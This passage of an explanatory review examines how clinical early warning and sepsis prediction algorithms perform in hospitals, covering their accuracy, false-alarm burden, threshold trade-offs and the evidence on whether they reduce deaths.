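| Health system | AUROC | AUROC before clinicians acted | Positive predictive value | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
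| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 13% | 14 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 26% | 29 |
| Emory (Georgia) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 25% | 37 |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 0.92 | 0.90 | 20% | 35 |

The new version outperformed the old one at every site, and its accuracy hardly fell when the researchers excluded scores that followed clinicians' orders. Among patients it correctly flagged, the median warning time ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first such order. However, a hospital like Michigan's that copied Emory's threshold of 37 would miss far more than 40% of its patients with sepsis.

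One weakness of this test is that staff could see the warnings. A warning may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders count towards classifying the patient as a sepsis case, which makes the model look more accurate than it is. Sepsis rates did not rise after the new version was introduced, so the effect was probably small.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the problem by running a locally trained copy silently at nine Massachusetts hospitals, through 198,494 encounters. Its AUROC was 0.89 and did not fall when they removed scores that followed cultures or antibiotics. They conclude that the model performs just as well before clinicians recognise sepsis. But when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC was 0.75. That is still far better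 than the old model's, but it suggests that some of the accuracy comes after clinicians first suspect sepsis.

The model also predicts sepsis less well on wards than in the emergency department, although a backup is especially needed on wards because patients there may go hours without being checked. Its AUROC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Emergency patients range from barely ill to critically ill, and telling those apart is easier than ranking ward patients who are all fairly sick.

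The model also cannot give a reliable score during the first hour to a patient without a blood count. Wong, Currey and colleagues excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis during that time, who were 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases, depending on the site. At Michigan, a sensitivity of 60% among the remaining 70% means that the model flagged about 42% of all patients with sepsis. Staff had probably recognised many of the excluded patients on arrival, so missing them reduces the model's value as a backup less than the 42% figure suggests.

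As of August 2025, Epic counted 731 hospitals on the new version. More than 100 health care organisations, many of which run several hospitals, were still using the old one.

### Patients who never enter the count

Sepsis-3 limits all of this evidence because it counts patients as cases only if they have signs of organ failure and a suspected infection. Researchers identify suspicion from orders for a culture and antibiotics. If no clinician suspects sepsis and the patient dies, the record contains no case of sepsis. If the algorithm had flagged that patient, the evaluators would have counted a false alarm.

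These studies can therefore show whether a warning comes before a late diagnosis, but not whether one comes for a patient who was never diagnosed. As a result, they slightly understate the positive predictive value and leave c unknown for the worst misses. Doctors could find such patients by reading whole charts, as they did in the Swiss emergency study by Hautz and colleagues, but few hospitals could do that for 200,000 encounters.

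The definition also places onset late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, researchers showed 153 clinicians written accounts of eight real cases and asked when they would start antibiotics. On average they chose a time 7.0 hours before Sepsis-3 onset. The Massachusetts researchers found a median lead time of 3.4 hours, so a typical warning would have come after an attentive clinician with the same facts had started treatment. The surveyed clinicians had a summary to read and had been asked for a decision, unlike a doctor covering sixty patients at night, but the comparison is still a reason to distrust lead times measured from Sepsis-3 onset.

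Existing warning systems distort the count further. If a nurse responds to a high NEWS score and the treatment works, the patient never reaches intensive care, and the record shows a high score followed by an uneventful recovery. A new algorithm that flagged the same patient would appear to have raised a false alarm. *The early warning paradox* (Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) uses data from King's College Hospital in London to show that evaluations can produce paradoxical results if they ignore the effect of existing systems.

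### Machine learning against a simple score

Many hospitals already use NEWS, so they need to know how much an algorithm adds to it. The largest comparison is *Complex models, marginal benefits*, a preprint covering 2.16 million admissions at 15 Danish hospitals between 2018 and 2023. Its machine-learning model predicted death within 24 hours from vital signs, age and sex, laboratory results and medical history. The researchers reweighted the data to allow for treatments that had changed patients' outcomes. The model reached an AUROC of 0.932, against 0.902 for NEWS.

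To turn that difference into something a ward would notice, they calculated net benefit, which subtracts a penalty for false alarms from the number of correct identifications:

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × p / (1 − p)

Here n is the number of patients and p is the risk at which staff would choose to act. If they would act on a 5% risk, they accept 19 false alarms for each correct one, so each false alarm offsets 1/19 of a correct identification. Over the range of p studied, machine learning gained at most 1.8 correct identifications per 10,000 patients over NEWS. At p = 5%, a gain of that size is equivalent to about 34 fewer false alarms per 10,000 patients.

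The researchers call this gain marginal, and add that only some of the extra identifications would save a life. Removing blood pressure and temperature from NEWS lost 1.7 identifications per 10,000, so the laboratory results, history and computation together added about as many identifications as those two measurements do.

The gain can never exceed the number of patients who die, and death within a day is rare. The average also includes many patients at almost no risk, whom no score could help, so the gain among the sickest could be much larger. Still, the average gain is far smaller than the gap Watson and colleagues found between NEWS and their best model in English emergency data. Part of that gap may come from the threshold they set for NEWS and from their model's use of the diagnosis as an input. They also predicted critical care, not just death. The Danish comparison is much larger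 and covers many hospitals, so it should count for more in predicting the gain elsewhere.

Edelson and colleagues (2024) ran six scores on the same ward patients at seven hospitals of the Yale New Haven system, covering nearly 363,000 encounters, and checked which patients died or moved to intensive care within 24 hours. According to Inside Precision Medicine, eCART was the only one of the six based on machine learning, and it performed best, finding more of the deteriorating patients with fewer false alarms. But Patient Safety Learning's *Early warning scores with and without artificial intelligence* (2024) reports that NEWS significantly outperformed the Epic Deterioration Index, a proprietary product. Whether a hospital would have gained accuracy by replacing NEWS therefore depends on which algorithm it chose.

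### False alarms in a thousand patients

The number of false alarms depends as much on how rare the disease is as on the algorithm's specificity, which is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag. The first Epic model at Michigan had a specificity of 83%.

At the published rate, 66 of every 1,000 patients there develop sepsis. The model flags 33% of them, or 22 patients, and misses the other 44. It also flags 17% of the 934 patients without sepsis, or 159, so staff receive warnings about 181 patients, of whom 22 have sepsis. If the share of timely treatment in the Michigan study applies, clinicians are already giving 17 of those 22 their antibiotics on time, which leaves 5 for whom a warning could make a difference.

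The next table repeats the calculation for the revised model. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the model silently at three hospitals around Boston, without local retraining. The last two rows use Dutta and colleagues' figures at two thresholds.

| Per 1,000 patients | With sepsis | Flagged correctly | Missed | False alarms |
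| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First model, Michigan | 66 | 22 | 44 | 159 |
| Revised model, Tufts hospitals | 33 | 20 | 13 | 120 |
| Revised model, Mass General Brigham, low threshold | 29 | 24 | 5 | 187 |
| Revised model, Mass General Brigham, higher threshold | 29 | 17 | 12 | 70 |

The studies define sepsis differently, so the first row is not strictly comparable with the others, but the revised model clearly misses a much smaller share of patients. Most of its warnings are still false. When only about 3% of patients have a disease, even a small error rate among the other 97% can produce more false alarms than there are real cases. At Tufts, where the specificity was almost 88%, staff would have had six false alarms for every true one.

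### What a different threshold costs

The two rows for Mass General Brigham describe the same algorithm and the same patients. Raising the threshold removes 117 false alarms per 1,000 patients and adds 7 missed cases of sepsis, or about 17 fewer false alarms for each additional miss. Whether that is a good trade depends on how staff respond to an alarm. If they count the patient's breaths and look at the chart, 17 needless checks seem worthwhile to find one case of sepsis. The burden of a false alarm is much greater if they respond with blood tests and broad-spectrum antibiotics.

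Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a positive predictive value of 60% might be a sensible compromise between useful warnings and alert fatigue. At Mass General Brigham, the revised model's positive predictive value did not exceed 50% at any threshold, even at scores that few patients reached. The 60% target seems too strict for a warning that only requires a quick look, but a hospital that adopted that target could not use this model.

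A low threshold can even reduce the number of sepsis patients whom staff find. Suppose staff have time to assess 100 flagged patients in every 1,000. At the higher threshold the algorithm flags 87, so staff see them all and find the 17 with sepsis. At the low threshold it flags 211, of whom 24 have sepsis. If staff cannot tell which warnings matter and see 100 of these patients at random, they find about 11 of the 24. *Using workload capacity indicators to evaluate rule-based early warning tools* (2026) suggests that hospitals consider how much work clinicians can absorb when they set a threshold, alongside sensitivity and positive predictive value.

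### Screening the warnings first

A hospital can also keep the threshold low and have someone check each warning before it interrupts the doctor. Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest that the bedside nurse or a short team huddle could do this, but they did not measure the effect of either.

In an invented example, a nurse spends five minutes on each of the 140 patients flagged per 1,000 at Tufts, 20 of whom have sepsis. The nurse refers 18 of those 20 to the doctor and dismisses 90 of the 120 false alarms. The doctor then hears about 48 patients instead of 140, and 38% of them have sepsis instead of 14%. The screening takes nearly 12 hours of nursing time, and the nurse wrongly dismisses two patients with sepsis.

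Wrongly dismissing those two patients may remove more than a tenth of the warnings' benefit. Suppose staff had already recognised sepsis in 15 of the 20 patients who had it, so the warnings told them something new about only 5. The 15 look ill, and a nurse will easily confirm them. Staff overlooked the signs in the other 5, and a nurse who takes only a quick look may well miss them too. If both wrongly dismissed patients are among those 5, the screen loses two-fifths of the benefit even though it keeps 90% of the true warnings.

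A screener can avoid some of this by taking new measurements instead of judging the patient by eye. A fresh breathing rate or lactate result gives the second stage information that neither the algorithm nor the doctor had. A huddle that only discusses the existing chart adds much less information.

### From false alarms to alert fatigue

Counting each patient once understates the burden of false alarms, because the revised model recalculates its score every 15 minutes and can issue warnings about the same patient all day. At Tufts, Tuttle and colleagues found six false alarms for each true one when they counted by patient, but 24 when they assessed each prediction during the stay, and the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62. Counting by patient also treats patients unequally, because it uses the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis for those who develop it, but the highest score from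 the entire stay for everyone else. In the four-system study, staff would have had to handle between 21 and 35 warnings to find one case of sepsis arising in the next 12 hours.

Hospitals often mute a patient's warnings for some hours after the first to avoid repetition. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the AUROC dropped to 0.53. Patients who later develop sepsis often trigger an early false alarm, and muting can then suppress a later, correct warning. In a simulation by Wong, Currey and colleagues, eight hours of muting greatly reduced the number of warnings. They recommend that hospitals adopt some form of muting, but acknowledge that it cannot make the warnings more accurate. The Tufts result suggests that a better rule would let a warning through if the score had risen sharply since the last one.

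These figures often raise a reasonable concern about alert fatigue, in which staff respond less to warnings because most prove useless. The sepsis studies establish the burden of warnings well, but they infer fatigue from the number of warnings. None of them follows the same nurses over months to see whether they respond more slowly as false alarms accumulate, or whether they start dismissing true warnings too, so the size of the effect on behaviour is still a guess.

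Staff may also not act on a score, even if it is accurate and rarely interrupts them. ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) describes an emergency department trial in which a machine-learning score called RISKINDEX predicted patients' prognosis at least as well as clinicians' intuition, with an AUROC of 0.84. Clinicians changed the treatment plan for 1 of the 644 patients in the group that received the score, and a subgroup of the clinicians rated its added value as low. They had usually already recognized who was seriously ill, or the score gave them no guidance on what to do. Clinicians may respond better to a sepsis warning because it points to a treatment.

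## Ward and emergency monitoring: who is warned and whether fewer patients die

To find out whether a warning system saves lives, a hospital has to compare deaths with and without it. Results from older systems are a reason for caution. British hospitals reported large falls in deaths and cardiac arrests after they adopted early warning scores, but *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a Cochrane review which concluded that conventional scores and rapid response teams may make little or no difference to deaths or cardiac arrests on adult wards.

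Hospitals have now recorded patient deaths for several newer systems. These systems differ in their models, but also in who receives the warnings and what those people are free to do in response.

| Who receives the warning | System | What the recipient should do | Comparison group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The whole care team | CONCERN | Notice a coloured icon and use their own judgement | Hospital units without the icon, chosen at random |
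| Nurses at a remote centre | Advance Alert Monitor | Read the record and contact the hospital's rapid response team | Hospitals that had not yet started |
| The bedside nurse | COMPOSER | Decide whether to tell the doctor | The same departments in earlier months |
| The treating clinician | TREWS | Confirm or reject suspected sepsis | Patients whose clinicians did not confirm promptly |
| The rapid response team | Epic Deterioration Index | Assess the patient | The same hospitals before the rollout |

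### The whole team

A worried nurse takes vital signs more often than the schedule requires and writes more notes. CONCERN, a program built by researchers in New York and Boston, uses these patterns in the record to predict deterioration within 24 hours. It updates the prediction hourly and shows it as a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list, where every nurse and doctor on the team can see it. The icon doesn't interrupt anyone or require a particular action.

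In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (2024), Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues randomly assigned 74 units in two American health systems to show the icon or carry on as usual. Hospital policies on when to call for help stayed the same in both groups. Across 60,893 hospital stays, 0.55% of patients died in units with the icon and 0.95% in the others. According to NEJM Clinician, a research digest for doctors, this amounts to one death avoided for every 250 patients.

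That figure slightly overstates the benefit because, by chance, the usual-care group had 12 of the trial's 21 intensive care units. After adjustment for time in intensive care, age and other illnesses, the hazard of death was still 36% lower with the coloured icon, which is a very large effect for such a simple intervention. It works out at about one death avoided for every 300 patients.

The way the trial counted deaths explains some of the difference. The researchers followed each patient only to the first bad event, so they counted a patient who went unexpectedly to intensive care and died there a week later only as a transfer. Death was the first event for 181 patients with the icon and 265 without it, but unexpected transfers were 25% more likely with the icon. The adjusted results imply that the icon group had roughly 100 fewer deaths and 100 more transfers than it would have had without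 the icon. In the five-hospital study of transfer delays, between a quarter and a third of ward patients who went to intensive care died. If the same share died here, later deaths among the extra transfers would offset 25 to 33 of the 100 deaths avoided.

The trial also excluded patients who had a do-not-resuscitate order before their first bad event. If a red icon prompted a doctor to talk to a dying man's family and they agreed to such an order, his death would be left out of the analysis. In a usual-care unit, the same man might have died without an order and been counted. It is unclear how often this happened, but it would have made the icon look more effective than it was.

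Kim, Kim and colleagues add that the researchers tested CONCERN largely in the hospitals where they had developed it, so it may do worse elsewhere. Despite these limitations, a randomised trial of this size is better evidence than the other systems in the table have. The trial supports a score that depends on nurses' extra monitoring, and Rossetti says in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* that it would not work without their input.

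Kim, Kim and colleagues report that patients did no better in CoMET, another randomised trial of a passive display of predicted risk. CONCERN's icon was passive too, so a warning doesn't seem to have to interrupt someone to help. The difference may be whether doctors learn something new from the display. A doctor can already see a patient's blood pressure, but may not know that the nurse has been back to the bedside four times since midnight.

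### Remote nurses

Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, has remote nurses screen the alerts from its Advance Alert Monitor before they reach the ward. The system calculates a risk score every hour from the electronic record. When the score of a patient on an ordinary or step-down ward crosses the threshold, a nurse reads the record and contacts the hospital's rapid response team if the danger looks real. This spares ward staff most of the false alarms, but the remote nurse has no measurements that the algorithm lacked.

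*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) studied the rollout of an alert system at 19 hospitals. The hospitals started at different times, so the researchers could compare patients who reached the alert threshold with similar patients at hospitals that had not yet started. The analysis covered 43,949 hospital stays, according to a systematic review, *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026). Deaths within 30 days of an alert were 16% lower where the system was live (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%), or 3 deaths avoided per 1,000 eligible patients.

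Because some hospitals were using the system while others were not, a general improvement in care over those years cannot easily explain the result. But the starting dates were not random, and Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2026) note in *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* that Kaiser also substantially increased rapid response staffing and reorganised how the teams worked. Escobar and colleagues therefore measured the combined effect of an algorithm, a remote nursing centre and a better-staffed response team, and a hospital that buys only the algorithm has no reason to expect the same result.

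### The bedside nurse

COMPOSER is a neural network that predicts sepsis from the electronic record. If a patient's data differ too much from its training cases, it returns "indeterminate" instead of a score, which reduces false alarms. Its developers at the University of California San Diego sent the warnings to emergency nurses. An emergency doctor there may have 15 to 20 patients at once and could take a long time to see a warning that appears only when someone opens the chart.

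*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 sepsis patients from before the launch of the COMPOSER model with 1,152 from the five months after it. Each nurse received fewer than two warnings a month. Nurses answered more than half of the warnings with "Will Notify MD Immediately" and closed only about 6% without answering. After the launch, 53% of patients received all the recommended sepsis treatments, compared with the 48% that the researchers expected without COMPOSER.

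The researchers estimated that COMPOSER reduced mortality among sepsis patients by 1.9 percentage points, or 22 deaths. Recorded mortality fell by less, from 10.3% before the launch to 9.5% after it. The estimate is larger because a statistical model fitted to earlier trends predicted that mortality would have risen to 11.4% without COMPOSER. More than half of the estimated benefit therefore comes from a predicted rise that did not happen. The prediction may be right, but there was no department without COMPOSER to check it against.

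The departments also recorded more sepsis patients after the launch, about 7.9 a day compared with 7.2 before it. That could reflect the season or a general increase in visits. It could also mean that warnings led doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for milder infections, which then met the definition of sepsis and lowered the death rate without saving anyone. If all of the roughly 110 extra patients had been mild cases who survived anyway, mortality among the rest would have been about 10.5%, slightly higher than before the launch. But average severity at the onset of sepsis was the same in both periods, so such a large increase in mild cases is unlikely.

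Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two departments, the one in a hospital that serves many poor and uninsured patients. The other was in a specialist referral centre, where warnings may have added less, but the study was too short to rule out chance as the reason for the difference. The researchers acknowledge that the effect might fade, and that they did not measure harm to patients who received antibiotics but did not have sepsis.

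### The treating clinician

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) sends its sepsis warning to the clinician responsible for the patient and prompts them to confirm it. Taj and colleagues describe the main study, which monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals and analysed 6,877 with sepsis whom the system had flagged. Patients whose clinician confirmed the alert within three hours had significantly fewer deaths, less organ failure and shorter stays than the rest.

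All of these patients had an alert, so the comparison is between those whose doctors responded quickly and those whose doctors responded slowly. The two groups differ in other ways that affect survival. A doctor readily confirms sepsis in a woman with a fever and an infected wound, but may hesitate over a confused elderly man with no fever, whose chances may be worse whatever the doctor does. Some doctors are also more attentive than others, and on a quiet ward both the response to the alert and the treatment that follows happen sooner.

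An invented example shows how large the resulting error can be. Suppose 1,000 patients with sepsis trigger an alert. 500 have clear signs, and 10% of them die. The other 500 have confusing signs, and 20% of them die. Doctors respond promptly to 80% of the clear cases and 40% of the confusing ones. Assume that a prompt response doesn't affect whether any patient survives.

| | Clear cases | Confusing cases | Deaths | Mortality |
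| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt response | 400 | 200 | 80 | 13.3% |
| Slow response | 100 | 300 | 70 | 17.5% |

In this example, prompt response appears to prevent 4 deaths per 100 patients but actually prevents none. Researchers can adjust for age, blood results and other illnesses, but not for how confusing a case was, because that isn't recorded. Prompt response can also look less helpful than it is if doctors respond fastest to the patients who are closest to death.

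Even a perfect adjustment would show only that patients do better when a doctor acts on sepsis early, which few people doubt. Some of the doctors who confirmed the alert within three hours had probably suspected sepsis already and would have treated it anyway. To estimate what TREWS adds, researchers would need a comparison group of patients whose doctors never saw an alert.

The COMPOSER study's explanation for the fall in deaths has the same problem. Patients got antibiotics sooner when the nurse promised to tell the doctor at once, and the researchers suggest this as a plausible mechanism. But nurses presumably made that promise for the patients who looked most clearly septic, and those patients would have been treated sooner anyway.

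### The rapid response team

At RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital group, warnings go directly to the critical-care staff who can treat the patient rather than to the ward. The group uses the Epic Deterioration Index, which combines 31 items, including vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age, into a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports that a score above 60 sends a message to the rapid response team's phones, unless the patient is already receiving intensive or comfort care, or has triggered another rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours.

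The results, published in NEJM AI in 2026, cover 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. According to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, the death rate among these patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and the share of high-risk stays in which the team was activated rose from 25.3% to 37.5%. Transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly.

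Before adjustment, the odds of death fell by 24%. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the reduction was 18%, so the later patients were at somewhat lower risk to begin with. From a starting death rate of 23.1%, 18% lower odds means about 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 patients. Over the same period, the team was activated for about 12 more patients per 100. If those extra activations produced the whole benefit, more than one in four of them prevented a death, which would be a remarkably high rate for a bedside visit. The team may also have reached some patients sooner than it otherwise would have, but more likely something other than the team caused part of the drop in deaths.

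The researchers attribute the result to the combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and automatic messages. Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author, said the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm". A comparison of earlier and later patients cannot establish the value of the messages, though Pennic's article claims the study "proved" it.

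*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) also evaluates the same index, on four general medical wards in one hospital, where a score above a threshold triggered an alert and a joint response by nurses and doctors. The study uses a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients just above the threshold with patients just below it, instead of comparing different periods. These patients are almost equally ill, but only those above the threshold trigger the alert. If outcomes jump at the threshold, the response to the alert is the likely cause.

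In the main analysis of 963 patients, the alert lowered the chance of an escalation (a call to the rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest) by 10.4 percentage points (confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). The design gives convincing evidence that the alert caused the reduction, but the estimate is imprecise, applies only to patients near the threshold and does not cover deaths as a separate outcome.

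The two studies also interpret calls to the rapid response team in opposite ways. In New Jersey, more calls were part of the treatment, while on these four wards a call was a bad outcome that the alert was supposed to prevent. Both interpretations make sense. If ward nurses and doctors get the alert, they may treat the patient before anyone needs the team, so a hospital can't judge a monitor by whether team calls go up or down.

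An older British study, *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017), tested an electronic system that used no machine learning and relayed abnormal vital signs from two ward areas straight to a rapid response team. Notifications rose from 405 to 524, and deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients to 147 among 2,263. This was another before-and-after comparison, so the fall may have other causes. Do-not-resuscitate orders also rose, from 99 to 135. This supports the worry about CONCERN, because it suggests that earlier attention to dying patients can lead to more do-not-resuscitate orders, which removed patients from that trial's count.

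### Randomised trials of sepsis alerts

Researchers have also tested sepsis alerts in randomised trials, though mostly for their effect on treatment. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* summarises a trial at one Thai hospital in which 68% of sepsis patients in the machine-learning alert group received antibiotics within an hour of reaching the emergency department, compared with about 60% in the usual-care group. The difference shrank to 5.5 percentage points by three hours. Because treatment in the first hour rather than the second seems to make little difference to survival, a shift of this size would probably save few lives, and a small trial would be unlikely to detect the effect.

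Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) randomised 598 emergency patients with sepsis at one American hospital. For half of them, a warning system flagged the patient in the record and notified a pharmacist. Taj and colleagues report that these patients got antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others, and spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. A gain of a day and a half seems large for antibiotics given about 40 minutes sooner, so it may be partly due to chance.

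The algorithm in that trial was Epic's sepsis score, which did badly in outside tests. The result doesn't contradict those tests, because a trial of patients with sepsis leaves out false alarms, and the model may have flagged many patients whom doctors already suspected of having it. Its warning could still be useful if treatment was delayed after doctors suspected sepsis, for example because nobody had prepared the drug. In that case, the pharmacist would have helped by speeding up the response.

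SCREEN, a Saudi trial on ordinary wards, is the most informative of the three about deaths. Its alert used qSOFA, a simple score that counts fast breathing, low blood pressure and altered alertness. According to the protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the alert went to the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the patient's doctors, and the bedside nurse and a doctor both had to acknowledge it. At first, the software recorded alerts on all 45 wards but hid them from staff. Every two months, the alerts became visible on five more wards, in random order.

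Masking the alerts on control wards gave the researchers a fair comparison, because the software identified patients there by the same rule. The results, published in JAMA in 2024, showed that patients were less likely to die in hospital within 90 days when the alert was visible. However, alerts became visible on more wards as the trial went on, so other changes during those years could also have affected deaths. *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* notes that some of the wards had to take Covid-19 patients. Still, the result suggests that a score simple enough for a nurse to work out at the bedside can save lives if two people have to respond to it.

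### What else changes when the software arrives

When hospitals introduce a monitoring algorithm, they usually also train nurses to recognise deterioration, agree on who should call whom, appoint staff to promote the system and meet to discuss the results. Staff also know that someone is counting deaths. A before-and-after study includes the effects of these changes and of that awareness in its estimate of the algorithm's effect.

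One good way to detect these other influences is to look at patients who never triggered an alert. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* describes a study by Winslow and colleagues, who ran a deterioration model silently for ten months, introduced it over two months and then used it openly for ten more. Mortality fell significantly among patients above the alert threshold, but it also fell among those below it, for whom staff received no alert. Unlike the alerts, training and extra attention could have helped both groups.

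Deaths may also have been falling already. *Digital innovation in healthcare* examines sepsis screening tools in the English health service, using records of 718,000 patients from 2010 to 2020. The odds of death were 5% to 12% lower after the trusts introduced their tools. After the researchers adjusted for earlier trends, the reduction remained significant in two of the three trusts that had introduced a tool. These results are encouraging, but a hospital in the third trust could have credited its tool with a decline in deaths that had already begun.

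Tampa General Hospital in Florida, which has made the best-known announcement of this kind, uses software from the data company Palantir to watch for sepsis and alert its rapid response team. IBTimes UK's *Palantir AI Software Saved Nearly 900 Lives at One Florida Hospital* reports that the hospital has halved sepsis deaths since 2021. TechSpot's *Palantir system helps Florida hospital save 886 lives* counts the lives saved since August 2022. Tampa Bay Business & Wealth's *How Tampa General turns innovation into patient care* reports more than 700 lives saved over three years and a fall of nearly 70% in deaths within 48 hours.

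None of these accounts describes a comparison group. Nobody can count saved lives directly, so a figure like 886 must be the number of expected deaths minus the number of actual deaths. The expected number usually comes from applying an old death rate to new patients. Suppose a hospital recorded 1,000 sepsis patients in one year and 100 of them died. The next year it has another 1,000 such patients and 100 die again, but new software also helps it recognise 800 milder cases, 8 of which are fatal. Mortality falls from 10% to 6%. At the old rate, 180 of the 1,800 patients would have died, and 108 did, so the hospital announces 72 lives saved, although the software has saved none.

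Tampa General may well have saved many lives. To show that it did, the hospital would need to report how many sepsis patients it recorded each year, how ill they were, how many died at any point during their stay, and what happened over the same period at similar hospitals without the software. The 48-hour figure is particularly hard to interpret because it counts a patient as a success if intensive care keeps him alive until the third day, even if he dies later that day.

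### When there is no team to call

The Korean study by Kim, Yoo and colleagues seems to show that an algorithm can make a difference even in hospitals with no team to send, which is surprising if the response matters as much as these studies suggest. The study examined 164,761 admissions at three mid-sized hospitals that had no rapid response team and hired no extra staff. The software, DeepCARS, predicts cardiac arrest within 24 hours from four routine vital signs. When its score reached 90 out of 100, it showed a warning to the bedside nurse and the doctor, who decided how to respond.

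After the hospitals introduced the system, cardiac arrests on the wards were 21% less frequent and deaths in hospital 15% less frequent, even though patients in the later group were slightly older and sicker. These figures are adjusted for age, illness and season.

The detailed results fit poorly with the idea that the warnings helped patients. The time from a first alert to critical care or to stronger antibiotics was not significantly shorter than before. The adjusted results imply about 30 fewer cardiac arrests in the whole study, but about 100 fewer deaths just among patients with sepsis. These numbers could both be right, because earlier treatment can save a patient who would have died without a cardiac arrest on the ward. But it is odd for software that predicts cardiac arrest to prevent so many more deaths than arrests without clearly speeding up treatment.

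The main analysis did not adjust for calendar year, because the hospitals' periods with and without the software overlapped only briefly. The researchers therefore also matched patients within the same hospital and year. Deaths were still lower, by 29%, but the estimate for cardiac arrests was too imprecise to interpret. Matching within a year makes a long-term trend a less likely explanation, but it does not rule out an effect of the training that all ward staff received when the software was introduced. Several of the researchers work for VUNO, which makes DeepCARS.

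A randomised trial of the same software, VITAL-MD, should give a better answer. Kim, Kim and colleagues describe four Korean university hospitals that switched to DeepCARS one at a time, in random order, between April 2025 and March 2026. Results are due in 2027. The hospitals already had rapid response teams, and the trial replaced their scores without adding staff or changing how the teams work. The researchers also set each hospital's threshold to produce about as many alerts as before. If fewer patients have cardiac arrests, better selection of patients to flag will be a much more plausible explanation than extra help or alerts.

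The trial could still miss a real benefit. Its planners assumed that DeepCARS would cut cardiac arrests among flagged patients by 40%, from 6.7% to about 4%. If the true reduction is nearer the 21% seen in the three smaller hospitals, the trial has much less than its intended 80% chance of detecting it. Because the trial randomises the order of only four hospitals, a local event, such as a staff shortage at one of them, could also distort the result.

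### How much depends on the response

Taj and colleagues conclude that benefit seems to depend on how hospitals route and act on alerts as much as on how well the model predicts. Comparisons between systems support this conclusion. The Epic Deterioration Index was less accurate than NEWS at Yale, yet deaths fell where its alerts brought in a critical-care team. Epic's first sepsis model was close to chance at predicting sepsis before clinicians acted, but patients got antibiotics sooner when its alerts also went to a pharmacist. In SCREEN, fewer patients died with an alert that was based on three bedside signs and required staff to reply.

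The size of the effects supports the same conclusion. In the Danish comparison, machine learning made at most 1.8 more correct identifications per 10,000 patients than NEWS, while CONCERN's adjusted result amounts to about 34 fewer deaths per 10,000. The two studies measured different things, and CONCERN may detect danger that vital signs do not show. Still, it is hard to see how a monitor could prevent so many deaths through better identification alone.

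The algorithm still matters, because even a well-staffed team can't help patients whom nobody flags. The Cochrane review found little difference in hospitals that had teams and simple scores, which is a reason not to credit the response alone. Those teams may have been called too rarely or too late, and a better score might make them useful. VITAL-MD comes closest to testing that possibility.

None of these studies keeps the algorithm the same and randomly varies the response. A trial could give every ward the same score and randomly assign half of them an extra critical-care nurse at night. If deaths fell on those wards, hospitals would know to spend any extra money on staff first. Without such a trial, the importance of response capacity can only be inferred from systems that differ in many other ways, and the Korean hospitals without teams are a reason to be cautious about that inference.

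Responding to warnings also takes staff time and, in some hospitals, beds. At the RWJBarnabas rates, 1,000 high-risk stays produce about 122 more team activations than before. If two people spend half an hour on each, that is 122 hours of critical-care work, during which someone else has to cover their other patients or those patients wait. With CONCERN, a hospital with 30,000 similar admissions a year might expect about 100 more unexpected transfers to intensive care, or two a week. A hospital whose unit is already full can't take them without making others wait. Liu, who reviewed the trial for the medical digest JournalFeed, admired the system but advised hospitals to increase intensive care capacity before adopting it.

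## Software that checks a single diagnosis: heart tracings, scans and language models

Some software checks a judgement that a clinician has just made or is about to make. For example, a program may analyse a heart tracing that a doctor has just read as normal. Ward monitors track patients when nobody is looking at them, but here the doctor is already with the patient, so the warning doesn't have to bring anyone to the bedside. However, the warning usually goes to the person whose judgement it contradicts, who has just found reasons for a different conclusion.

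Such a program can only check what somebody has ordered or written down. If a woman having a heart attack comes in with nausea and an aching jaw, and nobody suspects her heart, the program has no tracing to read. Her case lowers c, the share of staff's missed cases that the software flags, but it never appears in a study of how well the software reads tracings.

### Heart tracings

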